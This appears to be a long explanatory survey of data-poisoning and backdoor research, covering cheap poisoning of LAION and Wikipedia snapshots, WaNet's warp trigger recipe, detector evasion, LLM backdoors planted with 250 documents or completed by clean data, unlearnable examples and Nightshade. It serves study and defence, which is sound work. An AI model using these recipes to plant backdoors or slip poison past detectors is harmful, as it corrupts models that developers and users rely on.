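The researchers found that an attacker or a defender can partly predict which pictures are easy targets without running an attack. They trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 passes each and checked after every pass whether the network labelled each potential target correctly. A picture's score is the share of correct answers in its 4,000 checks. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 with the highest scores and 94% on the 50 with the lowest. The finished network's confidence could not replace this score, because aeroplanes that it labelled with 99.99% confidence were still easy targets if their scores were lower.

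A low score can also mean that the network misclassifies the picture even without poisoning. One car had a score of 0.03, so clean networks had mislabelled it in almost every check, and an attacker would gain little by targeting it. The score is much better at separating the extremes than at ranking ordinary pictures. Among 200 random aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. The score failed on TinyImageNet, where in one test the attack succeeded more often on high-scoring pictures than on low-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this failure to the small number of training pictures per class.

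The differences between targets matter most when the attacker can alter few pictures. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on 96% of high-scoring dogs and 99% of low-scoring ones. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates fell to 26% and 66%.

### Getting poison into a real dataset

This attack requires the attacker to get pictures into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this can be done cheaply. LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, is distributed as a list of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, so anyone can buy such a domain and put a different picture at the old address.

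At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by spending $60 a year on domains. The researchers bought some domains from each of ten datasets and, without serving any poison, recorded over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they also replaced 1,000 pictures with poisons. The original pictures were hosted on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. A CLIP-style model trained on that copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time.

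Someone who buys a domain can replace its images but can't change their captions, so the researchers picked image addresses whose captions already mentioned the class they wanted. The new images don't have to match the captions, because nobody checks hundreds of millions of pairs by eye. Clean-label poisons are therefore more useful against smaller datasets that people label or review.

Attackers could also poison datasets, mainly text ones, through Wikipedia. It publishes snapshots of its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it is copied. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a moderator reversed it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could have worked for 6.5% of English articles, though bans and limits on editing would reduce the number.

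Researchers looked for signs that anyone had poisoned LAION-400M or an older dataset, CC3M, through expired domains, and found none. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a cruder attempt at poisoning, a protest in which users of the art site ArtStation uploaded pictures reading "NoAI" to taint the training data of future image generators.

After the researchers warned the maintainers, those of six of the ten datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The most popular download program can now check the hashes and discard any picture that doesn't match. This stops the expired-domain attack but wastes many pictures. Of CC3M's 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes. Websites had presumably resized or recompressed most of the others.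 Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

Current models' exposure is harder to judge. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell how much new image generators still rely on LAION.

### Why the usual checks miss it

Checking the labels doesn't help, because they are correct. Inspecting the images for alterations is also unreliable. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the altered, correctly labelled poison images.

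An accuracy test can't reveal one wrong answer. Even if the target were among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, misclassifying it would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. That is smaller than the variation between runs in the experiments by Han and colleagues, where the accuracy of undefended networks had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 points.

Filters that look for outliers are more likely to catch feature-collision poisons, which sit among pictures of another class in feature space. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient-matching poisons were spread through feature space much like clean pictures, so filters did little better than guessing. Another defence, differentially private training, adds noise to limit the influence of any one picture, but reducing the attack's success below 15% this way lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

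Filters also perform poorly outside image classification. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) attacked malware detectors that learn from labels supplied by antivirus software. With labels from 13 antivirus programs, the attack succeeded 92% of the time. Its success rate was similar against most combinations of detector and defence, including filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class.

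### Cleaning the data with 22 verified pictures

Han and colleagues assume that the defender has already found a couple of the poisons. Their method, SAGE, published in October 2026, compares every training picture with a small set that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the set has 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, turns each picture into 256 features. For a training picture i and each verified picture j, SAGE calculates the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ of their features, and then a weighted vote:

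score of i = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)

Here gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean picture, and a larger τ gives the closest matches more weight. SAGE removes the picture if its score is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 10 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean pictures. Its score is 0.85, so SAGE removes it.

SAGE found, on average, at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every CIFAR-10 test of feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, while removing 1.5% to 2% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the pictures it removed were clean. The table compares SAGE with three other cleaning methods against gradient matching at 16/255. Deep k-NN removes pictures whose labels differ from their nearest neighbours' labels, EPIC removes pictures with isolated gradients, and Meta-Sift ranks pictures by how clean they seem.

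| Method | Poisons found, of 500 | Pictures removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |

The number of poisons found is better evidence for SAGE than the attack's success rate. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisons in place, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell by almost five points after 225 of the 50,000 pictures were removed, far more than so small a loss should cause. The networks trained on cleaned data probably differed from the undefended ones in some other way, which would make every method in the table look better at stopping the attack and worse for accuracy. Each success rate also comes from only 20 trials, so a rate of 5% means one successful attack.

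SAGE did less well on TinyImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons and cut the success of bullseye polytope from 30% to 10%.

SAGE needs two verified poisons, which are hard to get because they have to come from the attack in progress. Someone must already suspect the attack and be able to recognise pictures that most professional inspectors miss. The verified clean pictures also have to cover the classes evenly. When the researchers chose them at random, SAGE discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures instead of a few hundred.

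An attacker who knows about SAGE could try to make the poisons less alike. In the example with a τ of 10, reducing the similarity to the verified poisons from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the score to 0.42, so the picture stays in the training set. Han and colleagues argue that their set-up makes this harder, partly because SAGE's network learned from different data. But that data, CIFAR-100, is public, so an attacker could train a similar network. Carlini and Wagner evaded one of the ten detectors they tested using only a copy trained on different digits.

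## WaNet: a hidden trigger made by slightly warping the image

Poison Frogs and its successors make a network mislabel one picture, which the attacker has to choose before training. With a backdoor, the network learns to give the attacker's label to any picture that contains the trigger, so the attacker can choose the pictures after training.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this with visible marks. They copied some training pictures, put a small mark on each copy, gave each copy the wrong label they wanted the network to predict, and trained the network on the originals and the copies. On MNIST, the mark was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in normal digits. They tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong one. The trigger failed at most 0.09% of the time, and the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

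They also attacked a traffic-sign detector, using stickers the size of a Post-it note. The detector labelled 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% without a backdoor. However, the backdoor that used a sticker showing a bomb lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer might have noticed by checking each class separately. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office. In a single photograph, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

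### One warp for every picture

Anyone who looks at the stop sign can see the Post-it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a slight warp of the whole picture as the trigger instead. The stAdv attack also warps pictures, but it calculates a new warp for each one to fool a finished network. WaNet applies the same random warp to every picture, and the network learns to respond to it during training. The attacker makes the warp once:

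1. Lay a grid of 4 by 4 points over the picture and give each point a random horizontal and vertical shift.
2. Divide the shifts by their average size and multiply them by a strength s, set to 0.5.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the points to get a shift for every pixel.
4. Trim any shift that would reach outside the picture.

If four of the random numbers are 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.3, their average size, ignoring signs, is 0.3, and the shifts become 0.17, −0.5, 0.83 and −0.5. The units appear to be pixels, so the points move by an average of half a pixel along each axis.

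Training on clean and warped pictures alone produced a working backdoor, but the network had learned the wrong thing. It responded to small traces that warping leaves in the pixels, and a standard detector found it. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode". Each training picture gets one of three treatments at random:

| Treatment | Share of pictures | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Correct |
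| The chosen warp | 10% | The attacker's |
| The chosen warp plus a random shift at every pixel | 20% | Correct |

Many correctly labelled pictures now contain traces of warping too, so only the exact warp predicts the attacker's label. The finished networks gave these results, in percent:

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success with the chosen warp | Accuracy with other warps |
|---|---|---|---|
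| MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |
| CelebA (faces) | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 |

When the researchers used a phone to photograph 50 warped pictures displayed on a screen, the backdoor still worked on 96% of them.

WaNet assumes that the attacker controls the whole training run and hands over a finished network. Someone who can only supply data has a harder task. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of the training data with WaNet images but did not change the training procedure. On CIFAR-10, the warp worked only 60% to 64% of the time. They also used different networks and trained them for less time than the WaNet paper did, so the loss of control may not fully explain the lower success rate.

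### Whether people see the warp

Nguyen and Tran asked 40 people to judge whether pictures of traffic signs were genuine. For each of five attacks, they explained how the attack changed the pictures, then showed 25 originals and 25 altered versions.

| Trigger | Altered pictures missed | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Blended-in image | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 2.7% | 2.6% |
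| Fake reflection (ReFool) | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% |

WaNet is clearly the hardest of the five to see. But people still caught 61.4% of its pictures, which contradicts the paper's claim that humans can't detect them. On the signal detection measure used earlier for M-Attack-V2, WaNet's d′ is 0.29 + 0.94 = 1.23, so the warp was easier to see than M-Attack-V2's noise at 8/255 and harder than its noise at 16/255. Traffic signs may be a hard test for a warp because people know what shape they should be. Two of the pictures that people caught most often showed a circle that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

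### Why correct labels make a trigger harder to plant

A faint trigger does not hide a false label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that a crude check can find mislabelled pictures. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to rank a CIFAR-10 training set by loss. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the 100 poisoned pictures.

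Turner and colleagues tried putting the trigger only on pictures that already belonged to the attacker's target class, but this mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. A network can recognise a bird by its wings and beak, so training does little to make it associate a mark in the corner with "bird".

Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by making the bird harder for the network to recognise. One method uses an image generator to blend the bird slightly towards another class. The other runs projected gradient descent against a separate network and then adds the trigger. In both cases a person still sees a bird, but the network can learn the trigger more easily than the bird's features. They also made the trigger fainter in training and repeated it in all four corners so that random cropping wouldn't remove it. The attacker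 can still use the full-strength trigger after training.

According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label backdoors generally need more poisoned examples than those that use mislabelled data, and still succeed less often. *Narcissus* (2022), however, planted a clean-label backdoor by altering only 0.05% of the training set, or 0.5% of the attacker's target class.

### Poison that stands apart inside the network

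Two detectors from 2018 look for poisoned images by examining the network's features instead of the images' pixels. The network may give a stop sign with a sticker the same label as a real speed-limit sign, but for different reasons, so the features of the two images should differ.

The spectral signature method comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It trains a network on the suspect data and takes the features R(x) of all the pictures with a given label. It then finds the direction v in which these features vary most, and scores each picture by how far it lies from the average R̄ in that direction:

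score = ( (R(x) − R̄) · v )²

The defender removes the highest scorers, one and a half times as many as the most poisons expected, and retrains. The paper proves that this can separate the two groups if their averages are far enough apart:

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / p

Here p is the fraction of pictures that are poisoned, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance within each group in any direction. A distance of 7.7σ is enough for the guarantee when 10% of the pictures are poisoned, but 24.5σ is needed when 1% are, because a few poisoned pictures barely affect the direction of greatest variation.

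Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to the CIFAR-10 training data, each with a small mark as the trigger, sometimes a single pixel. Across 16 main tests, the trigger worked 74% to 99.9% of the time before the data was cleaned. After cleaning, it worked at most 0.8 percentage points more often than on a network trained without poison. In one test, 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures remained after cleaning, but they were too few to restore the backdoor.

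Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each label's features into two clusters. The algorithm always produces two, so the defender has to judge whether one of them is poison. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while poison formed a smaller, separate cluster. The defender can also retrain without a cluster and check how the new network labels it. If the network labels most of the cluster's "speed limit" signs as stop signs, they are probably poison. The method needs no trusted data, but it assumes that poison makes up less than half of a class.

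Both methods depend on poisoned pictures differing from clean ones. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that mislabelled pictures are often the easiest kind to catch this way. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a clean-label attack, with 100 poisons among 800 pictures. The method flagged 135 pictures per test but found no poison in most tests, even though the researchers specified which class to search. Nguyen and Tran found that the scores of WaNet's pictures overlapped completely with those of clean ones. A customer who receives only a finished WaNet network couldn't run either method, since both need the training data. Defenders still use the idea, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) also assumes that a shared trigger gives the poisons a common direction.

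### Rebuilding the trigger from the finished network

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, checks a network for backdoors without needing the poisoned data. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to pictures from all the other classes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the patch as a shortcut across the decision boundary. Every class should need a fairly large patch unless the network has a backdoor, in which case the attacker's class needs only something like the trigger.

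The method tests whether a patch is suspiciously small by taking the difference between its size and the median size, then dividing by 1.4826 times the median deviation. Suppose the patches for five classes have sizes of 60, 55, 65, 58 and 12. The median size is 58, the deviations from it are 2, 3, 7, 0 and 46, and the median deviation is 3. The last class scores 46 / (1.4826 × 3) = 10.3, far above the usual threshold of 2.

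This search works if the trigger is a small patch that affects pictures of every class. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the search becomes less effective as triggers get larger. A trigger that works only on pictures of one class is also harder to detect, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a rebuilt CIFAR-10 "trigger" that resembles an aeroplane, which naturally makes the network answer "aeroplane", and notes that the search sometimes misses even the patches it was designed to find.

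Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that acts as the trigger, so it missed WaNet's warp. All the WaNet networks scored below the detection threshold, and those trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 scored lower than clean networks. Evading detection required the noise mode. Without it, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a small scatter of dots and detected the backdoor.

### Other triggers after the known one stops working

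A defender who finds the trigger can retrain the network to ignore it, but in March 2026 Abad and colleagues reported that this may not remove the backdoor. They averaged the network's features over clean pictures and over pictures with the trigger, and called the difference between the two averages the "backdoor direction". They then searched for a new perturbation of each picture that raises the probability of the attacker's label and pushes the features in that direction. On CIFAR-10 networks repaired with two existing defences, the original triggers worked 8% to 21% of the time, close to chance for ten classes, while the new perturbations worked 63% to 87% of the time.

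These new triggers are adversarial examples, calculated for one picture at a time using the network's weights, and adversarial examples don't need a backdoor to work. Plain targeted PGD, which ignores d, also reached the attacker's label on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255 for three of the four backdoors tested. Abad and colleagues don't report running their attack on clean networks, so their results don't show how much of its success comes from the backdoor. Even so, testing a repaired network with only the original trigger can't establish that it is safe.

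They also measured how much the triggers change a CIFAR-10 picture:

| Trigger | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| White patch, 3 by 3 pixels | 0.018 | 0.942 |
| WaNet's warp | 0.007 | 0.943 |
| New trigger for the patch network, 8/255 | 0.127 | 0.252 |
| New trigger for the patch network, 32/255 | 0.127 | 0.219 |

The paper calls the new triggers stealthy because their LPIPS is below 0.5, but by SSIM they are not. Both sets of figures are odd. Even random noise of 8 steps on a perfectly flat area has an SSIM of 0.48, and LPIPS should normally rise when the budget quadruples, so there may be a problem with the measurements. The figures for the original triggers are more plausible. By SSIM, the patch and the warp are equally faint, yet people missed over four times as many warped traffic signs as patched ones. SSIM is averaged over the whole picture, so a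 small patch that leaves most of the picture untouched hardly affects it.

### In text, poison is rare instead of faint

Text can't be changed as subtly as an image, where a pixel can shift by half a step. An attacker can choose an unobtrusive phrase as a trigger, but the poisoned document may still look very strange to a reader. Such a document stays hidden because nobody reads most of a language model's training data.

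Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how rare poisoned documents can be in the training data and still work. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

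The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the trigger caused rises of over 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about one in 620,000.

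Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and found that the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

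Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more poisoned data. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened with further training on clean text.

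### Clean data that completes a backdoor

In those experiments, mixing clean data in with the poison made little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where clean data creates the backdoor. In work published in November, they told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

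Longer training doesn't explain this, because the same number of training steps on the poison alone produced no German. Twenty times as much poison, without clean data, produced at most 4%.

The likely reason resembles the difficulty with clean-label triggers. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of writing numbers always occur together, so the model can link German to the task and ignore the name. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better clue. WaNet's noise mode provides a similar contrast. Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a simple formula for the share of the hidden behaviour that the model learns to show:

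L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the observed 72% isn't evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why enough poison sometimes works without clean data.

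The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The network learned to classify patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7s, but did the same for only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which had never been poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised that share to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the clean data has to contrast with the poison by showing the same digits without the patch.

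A company that tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful in the full training set. The language experiments used only two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all of these experiments adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Clarke and colleagues did not test the first stage of training, where Souly and colleagues had planted their backdoors.

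## Noise added to protect images from training: unlearnable examples and Nightshade

Owners of pictures also use data poisoning to defend their work. A photographer or illustrator who posts a picture online can't stop a company from copying it into a training set. Scrapers, the programs that collect pictures from the web, can ignore opt-out lists and the robots.txt files that site owners use to tell them to stay away. Some owners add noise to their pictures before posting them, so that a model trained on them learns little or learns something false. This is a form of clean-label poisoning, because the labels stay correct, and the owner uses it against the company training the model.

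### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, chose noise that makes pictures too easy. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture. Their method minimises it on the best version:

minimise over w the average of [ minimum of L(x + δ, y; w) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

To find the noise for CIFAR-10, the owner alternates between training a network and adjusting the pictures:

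1. Train a ResNet-18 on the current noisy pictures for ten steps.
2. Run 20 steps of projected gradient descent on every picture, moving downhill to lower the loss.
3. Repeat until the network gets fewer than 1% of the noisy pictures wrong.

The owner then discards the network and publishes the pictures. Finding the noise takes about 60% as much time as training a network normally.

A low loss prevents learning because it leaves almost no slope for training to follow. With the usual loss, the slope with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that class. A picture with a p of 0.1 has a slope of −0.9, while one with a p of 0.999 has a slope of −0.001 and so hardly changes the weights.

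A company's new network starts with random weights, so it has to learn the noise before the loss can fall. This happens quickly because the noise is a much simpler clue than the shape of a frog. Suppose every frog picture in CIFAR-10 carries the same random pattern of +8 and −8 steps across its 3,072 values. The network can detect the pattern by multiplying each value by the pattern's sign and averaging the results. The noise adds exactly 8 to that average. If the picture's own values typically lie 60 steps from their mean, they add only about 60/√3,072, or 1.1, in either direction, so one weighted sum is enough to recognise the class.

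Huang and colleagues did find that random noise works if all the pictures in a class share it, but a company can get round it by stopping training early. Their optimised noise worked throughout training, whether the pictures in a class shared one pattern or each had its own. These are ResNet-18's accuracies, in percent, on normal test pictures:

| Training pictures | No noise | Separate noise for each picture | No noise | One pattern per class |
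|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0 | 8.2 | 96.0 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 19.9 | 95.0 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0 | 14.8 | 70.5 | 4.0 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.4 | 12.2 | 76.5 | 2.7 |

The two ImageNet baselines differ because the test of separate noise used only a fifth of the pictures.

The noise could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range in the small pictures and 16/255 in ImageNet. Huang and colleagues call it imperceptible because earlier research treats 8/255 as imperceptible. But in Redgrave and Czajka's survey, people who had been warned to expect perturbations spotted most of the ones with a limit of 8/255. People don't inspect profile pictures that closely, so an owner may still find the noise acceptable.

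Making the noise fainter sharply reduces the protection. He, Tian and colleagues, in *Deferred Poisoning* (2026), tested the same kind of noise on CIFAR-10 at three budgets, with somewhat weaker networks:

| Network | No noise | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% | 87% | 83% | 27% |
| ResNet18 | 81% | 77% | 66% | 37% |
| ResNet50 | 78% | 76% | 74% | 32% |

At 3/255, where people would notice the noise much less often, all three networks learned almost as well as they did from clean pictures.

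### Noise that raises the loss

An owner can also do the opposite and turn the training pictures into ordinary adversarial examples against a network already trained on clean pictures. When Huang and colleagues calculated such noise separately for each picture, it did not stop a new network from learning. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reports that Fowl and colleagues later showed that adversarial examples can be effective poison.

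The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests why. Their network learned to recognise frogs from faint patterns in pictures of other things labelled "frog". If an owner adds frog patterns to pictures of dogs and keeps the label "dog", a new network may learn that those patterns mean "dog", and then call real frogs dogs. This should work best when the owner pushes all the dog pictures towards the same wrong class, since a network can't learn a consistent rule from noise that pushes them in many directions. That may be why the version Huang and colleagues tried was weak.

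Both kinds of noise thus tie a misleading clue to a correct label. The clue added by loss-lowering noise is absent from normal pictures, while the one added by loss-raising noise indicates a different label in normal pictures.

The owner doesn't know which network a company will train. Noise made on ResNet-18 carried over well to three other designs, leaving them with 19% to 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The neural tangent generalisation attack (NTGA) addresses the problem more directly by replacing the network with a mathematical limit, an infinitely wide network, whose training can be predicted with a formula called a kernel:

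K(x₁, x₂) = average over random starting weights of ∇w f(x₁; w) · ∇w f(x₂; w)

Here f is the network's output. A high value means that a training step on picture x₁ also changes the output for picture x₂ a lot. The attack can therefore calculate how noise on the training pictures would affect the answers on other pictures, and choose noise that raises the loss on them, without training a network.

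Hapuarachchi and Xiong's review, published in July 2026, describes NTGA as the first attack of this kind designed for unknown networks, but finds that several others, including the loss-lowering noise, now protect pictures better. It also reports that NTGA and several later methods share a weakness, because a linear classifier can separate the pictures they protect by class. Ordinary photographs are much harder to separate this way, so a company could fit a linear classifier to a suspicious dataset and treat unusually high accuracy as a warning.

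### When only some pictures carry the noise

The near-total failures above require noise on every training picture, which no single owner can arrange. Huang and colleagues protected part of CIFAR-10 and compared a network trained on everything with one trained on the clean part alone:

| Share of pictures protected | Accuracy, clean pictures only | Accuracy, clean and protected pictures |
|---|---|---|
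| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% |
| 100% | none left | 19.93% |

The company still gets a good model even if 80% of the pictures carry noise. Huang and colleagues' own figures suggest that the protected pictures improve the model a little, although they argue that the noise still works because those pictures contribute nothing. A network trained only on the unprotected 20% had 84.30% accuracy. Adding clean versions of the other pictures raised that to 94.95%, a gain of 10.65 points, while adding the protected versions gained 2.55 points, about a quarter as much. When only 20% of the pictures were protected, they kept about half their value, though differences that small may be chance.

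An owner who controls every image in a category can protect them more effectively. When researchers added noise to every bird picture in the training data, the network failed to recognise birds but still recognised the other classes. In a test with faces, they added noise to all the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people. The trained network recognised those 50 people in clean photographs 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time.

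But many face recognition systems don't need to have seen a person in training. They extract features from two photographs and check whether the features match. The network in the same experiment could still match photographs of the 50 protected people fairly well, because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's pictures. Its matching accuracy fell to nearly chance only when the researchers protected the entire training set.

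### Removing the clue

Adversarial training is effective against loss-lowering noise. It changes every picture by up to 8/255 at each step, which is enough to cancel noise of the same size, so the network can't rely on the noise to classify pictures. Adversarial training on the protected CIFAR-10 gave about 85% accuracy on normal pictures. Mądry and colleagues' network had reached 87.3% after adversarial training on clean pictures, so the noise may have lowered accuracy by only a couple of points. Raising the noise to 24/255 reduced accuracy to 79%, but noise that strong is easy to see.

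*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) tried to close this gap by choosing noise that keeps the loss low even after an adversary perturbs the picture again. When He and colleagues tested this version with ordinary training, the results were mixed. With a noise budget of 5/255, it lowered ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 40%, further than the original noise did, but it barely affected VGG16 on house numbers at any of the three budgets.

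Less compute-intensive treatments of the pictures can also help. Mixup, a common training method, blends random pairs of pictures and their labels. With Mixup, accuracy rose from about 20% to 58.5% when each picture had its own noise, but was only 17.6% when all the pictures in a class shared the same noise pattern.

Converting the pictures to greyscale targets noise in the colours. A standard formula for the grey value is:

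grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

When a picture is converted to greyscale, noise that raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4 changes the grey value by only 0.04 of a step, which is lost in rounding. If the noise raises all three colours by 8, grey also rises by 8 and the noise remains. JPEG recompression removes fine-grained noise but leaves smooth changes. Both treatments also remove colour or detail that could help the network classify the picture. Hapuarachchi and Xiong found NTGA vulnerable to image transformations as well as to adversarial training.

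A company must suspect poisoning before it will use a countermeasure. He and colleagues point out that these poisons can be noticed because the network does well on its training pictures and badly on clean ones held back for checking. They designed a poison that avoids this gap by letting the network learn to classify normally. It instead makes the loss sharply curved around each picture, so that small changes to an input cause errors. With this poison at 3/255, ResNet18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell only from 81% to 76%, while its accuracy against fast gradient sign method attacks fell from 60% to 24%. The poison suits a saboteur better than an owner who wants to withhold data, because the network still learns what the pictures show.

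### Nightshade and image generators

Artists worry more about image generators than about classifiers. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, the artist Karla Ortiz told Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, that she would love a tool that made generators produce pictures of bananas when someone put her name in a prompt. Zhao's group later built a similar tool.

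Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, start from the observation that a generator may train on billions of captioned pictures while only thousands show a particular concept. An attacker who wants to spoil one concept has to compete only with those. The crude way is to upload pictures of cats captioned "dog", which anyone comparing the picture with the caption can catch. Nightshade keeps a real picture of a dog and its honest caption, and changes how the picture looks to the generator:

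1. Choose a picture x whose caption clearly describes the concept to be spoiled, such as "dog".
2. Generate a typical picture a of an unrelated concept, such as "cat".
3. Search for a small perturbation that gives the dog the cat's features:

minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² over δ, subject to LPIPS(x + δ, x) ≤ 0.07

F is a public generator's image encoder, which turns pixels into the shorter list of numbers that the generator trains on. The attack is the feature collision used in Poison Frogs, applied to a generator. A person sees a dog captioned "dog", but the generator receives something close to a cat with that caption. After training on enough such examples, it draws cats when asked for dogs.

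About 100 Nightshade images were enough to corrupt a concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open image generator. The researchers added the poison while further training an already trained model, so the result doesn't show that 100 images would be enough among the billions used to train a model from scratch. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" affected prompts such as "puppy". Filtering images by training loss or by how well they matched their captions did not reliably stop the attack in the researchers' tests.

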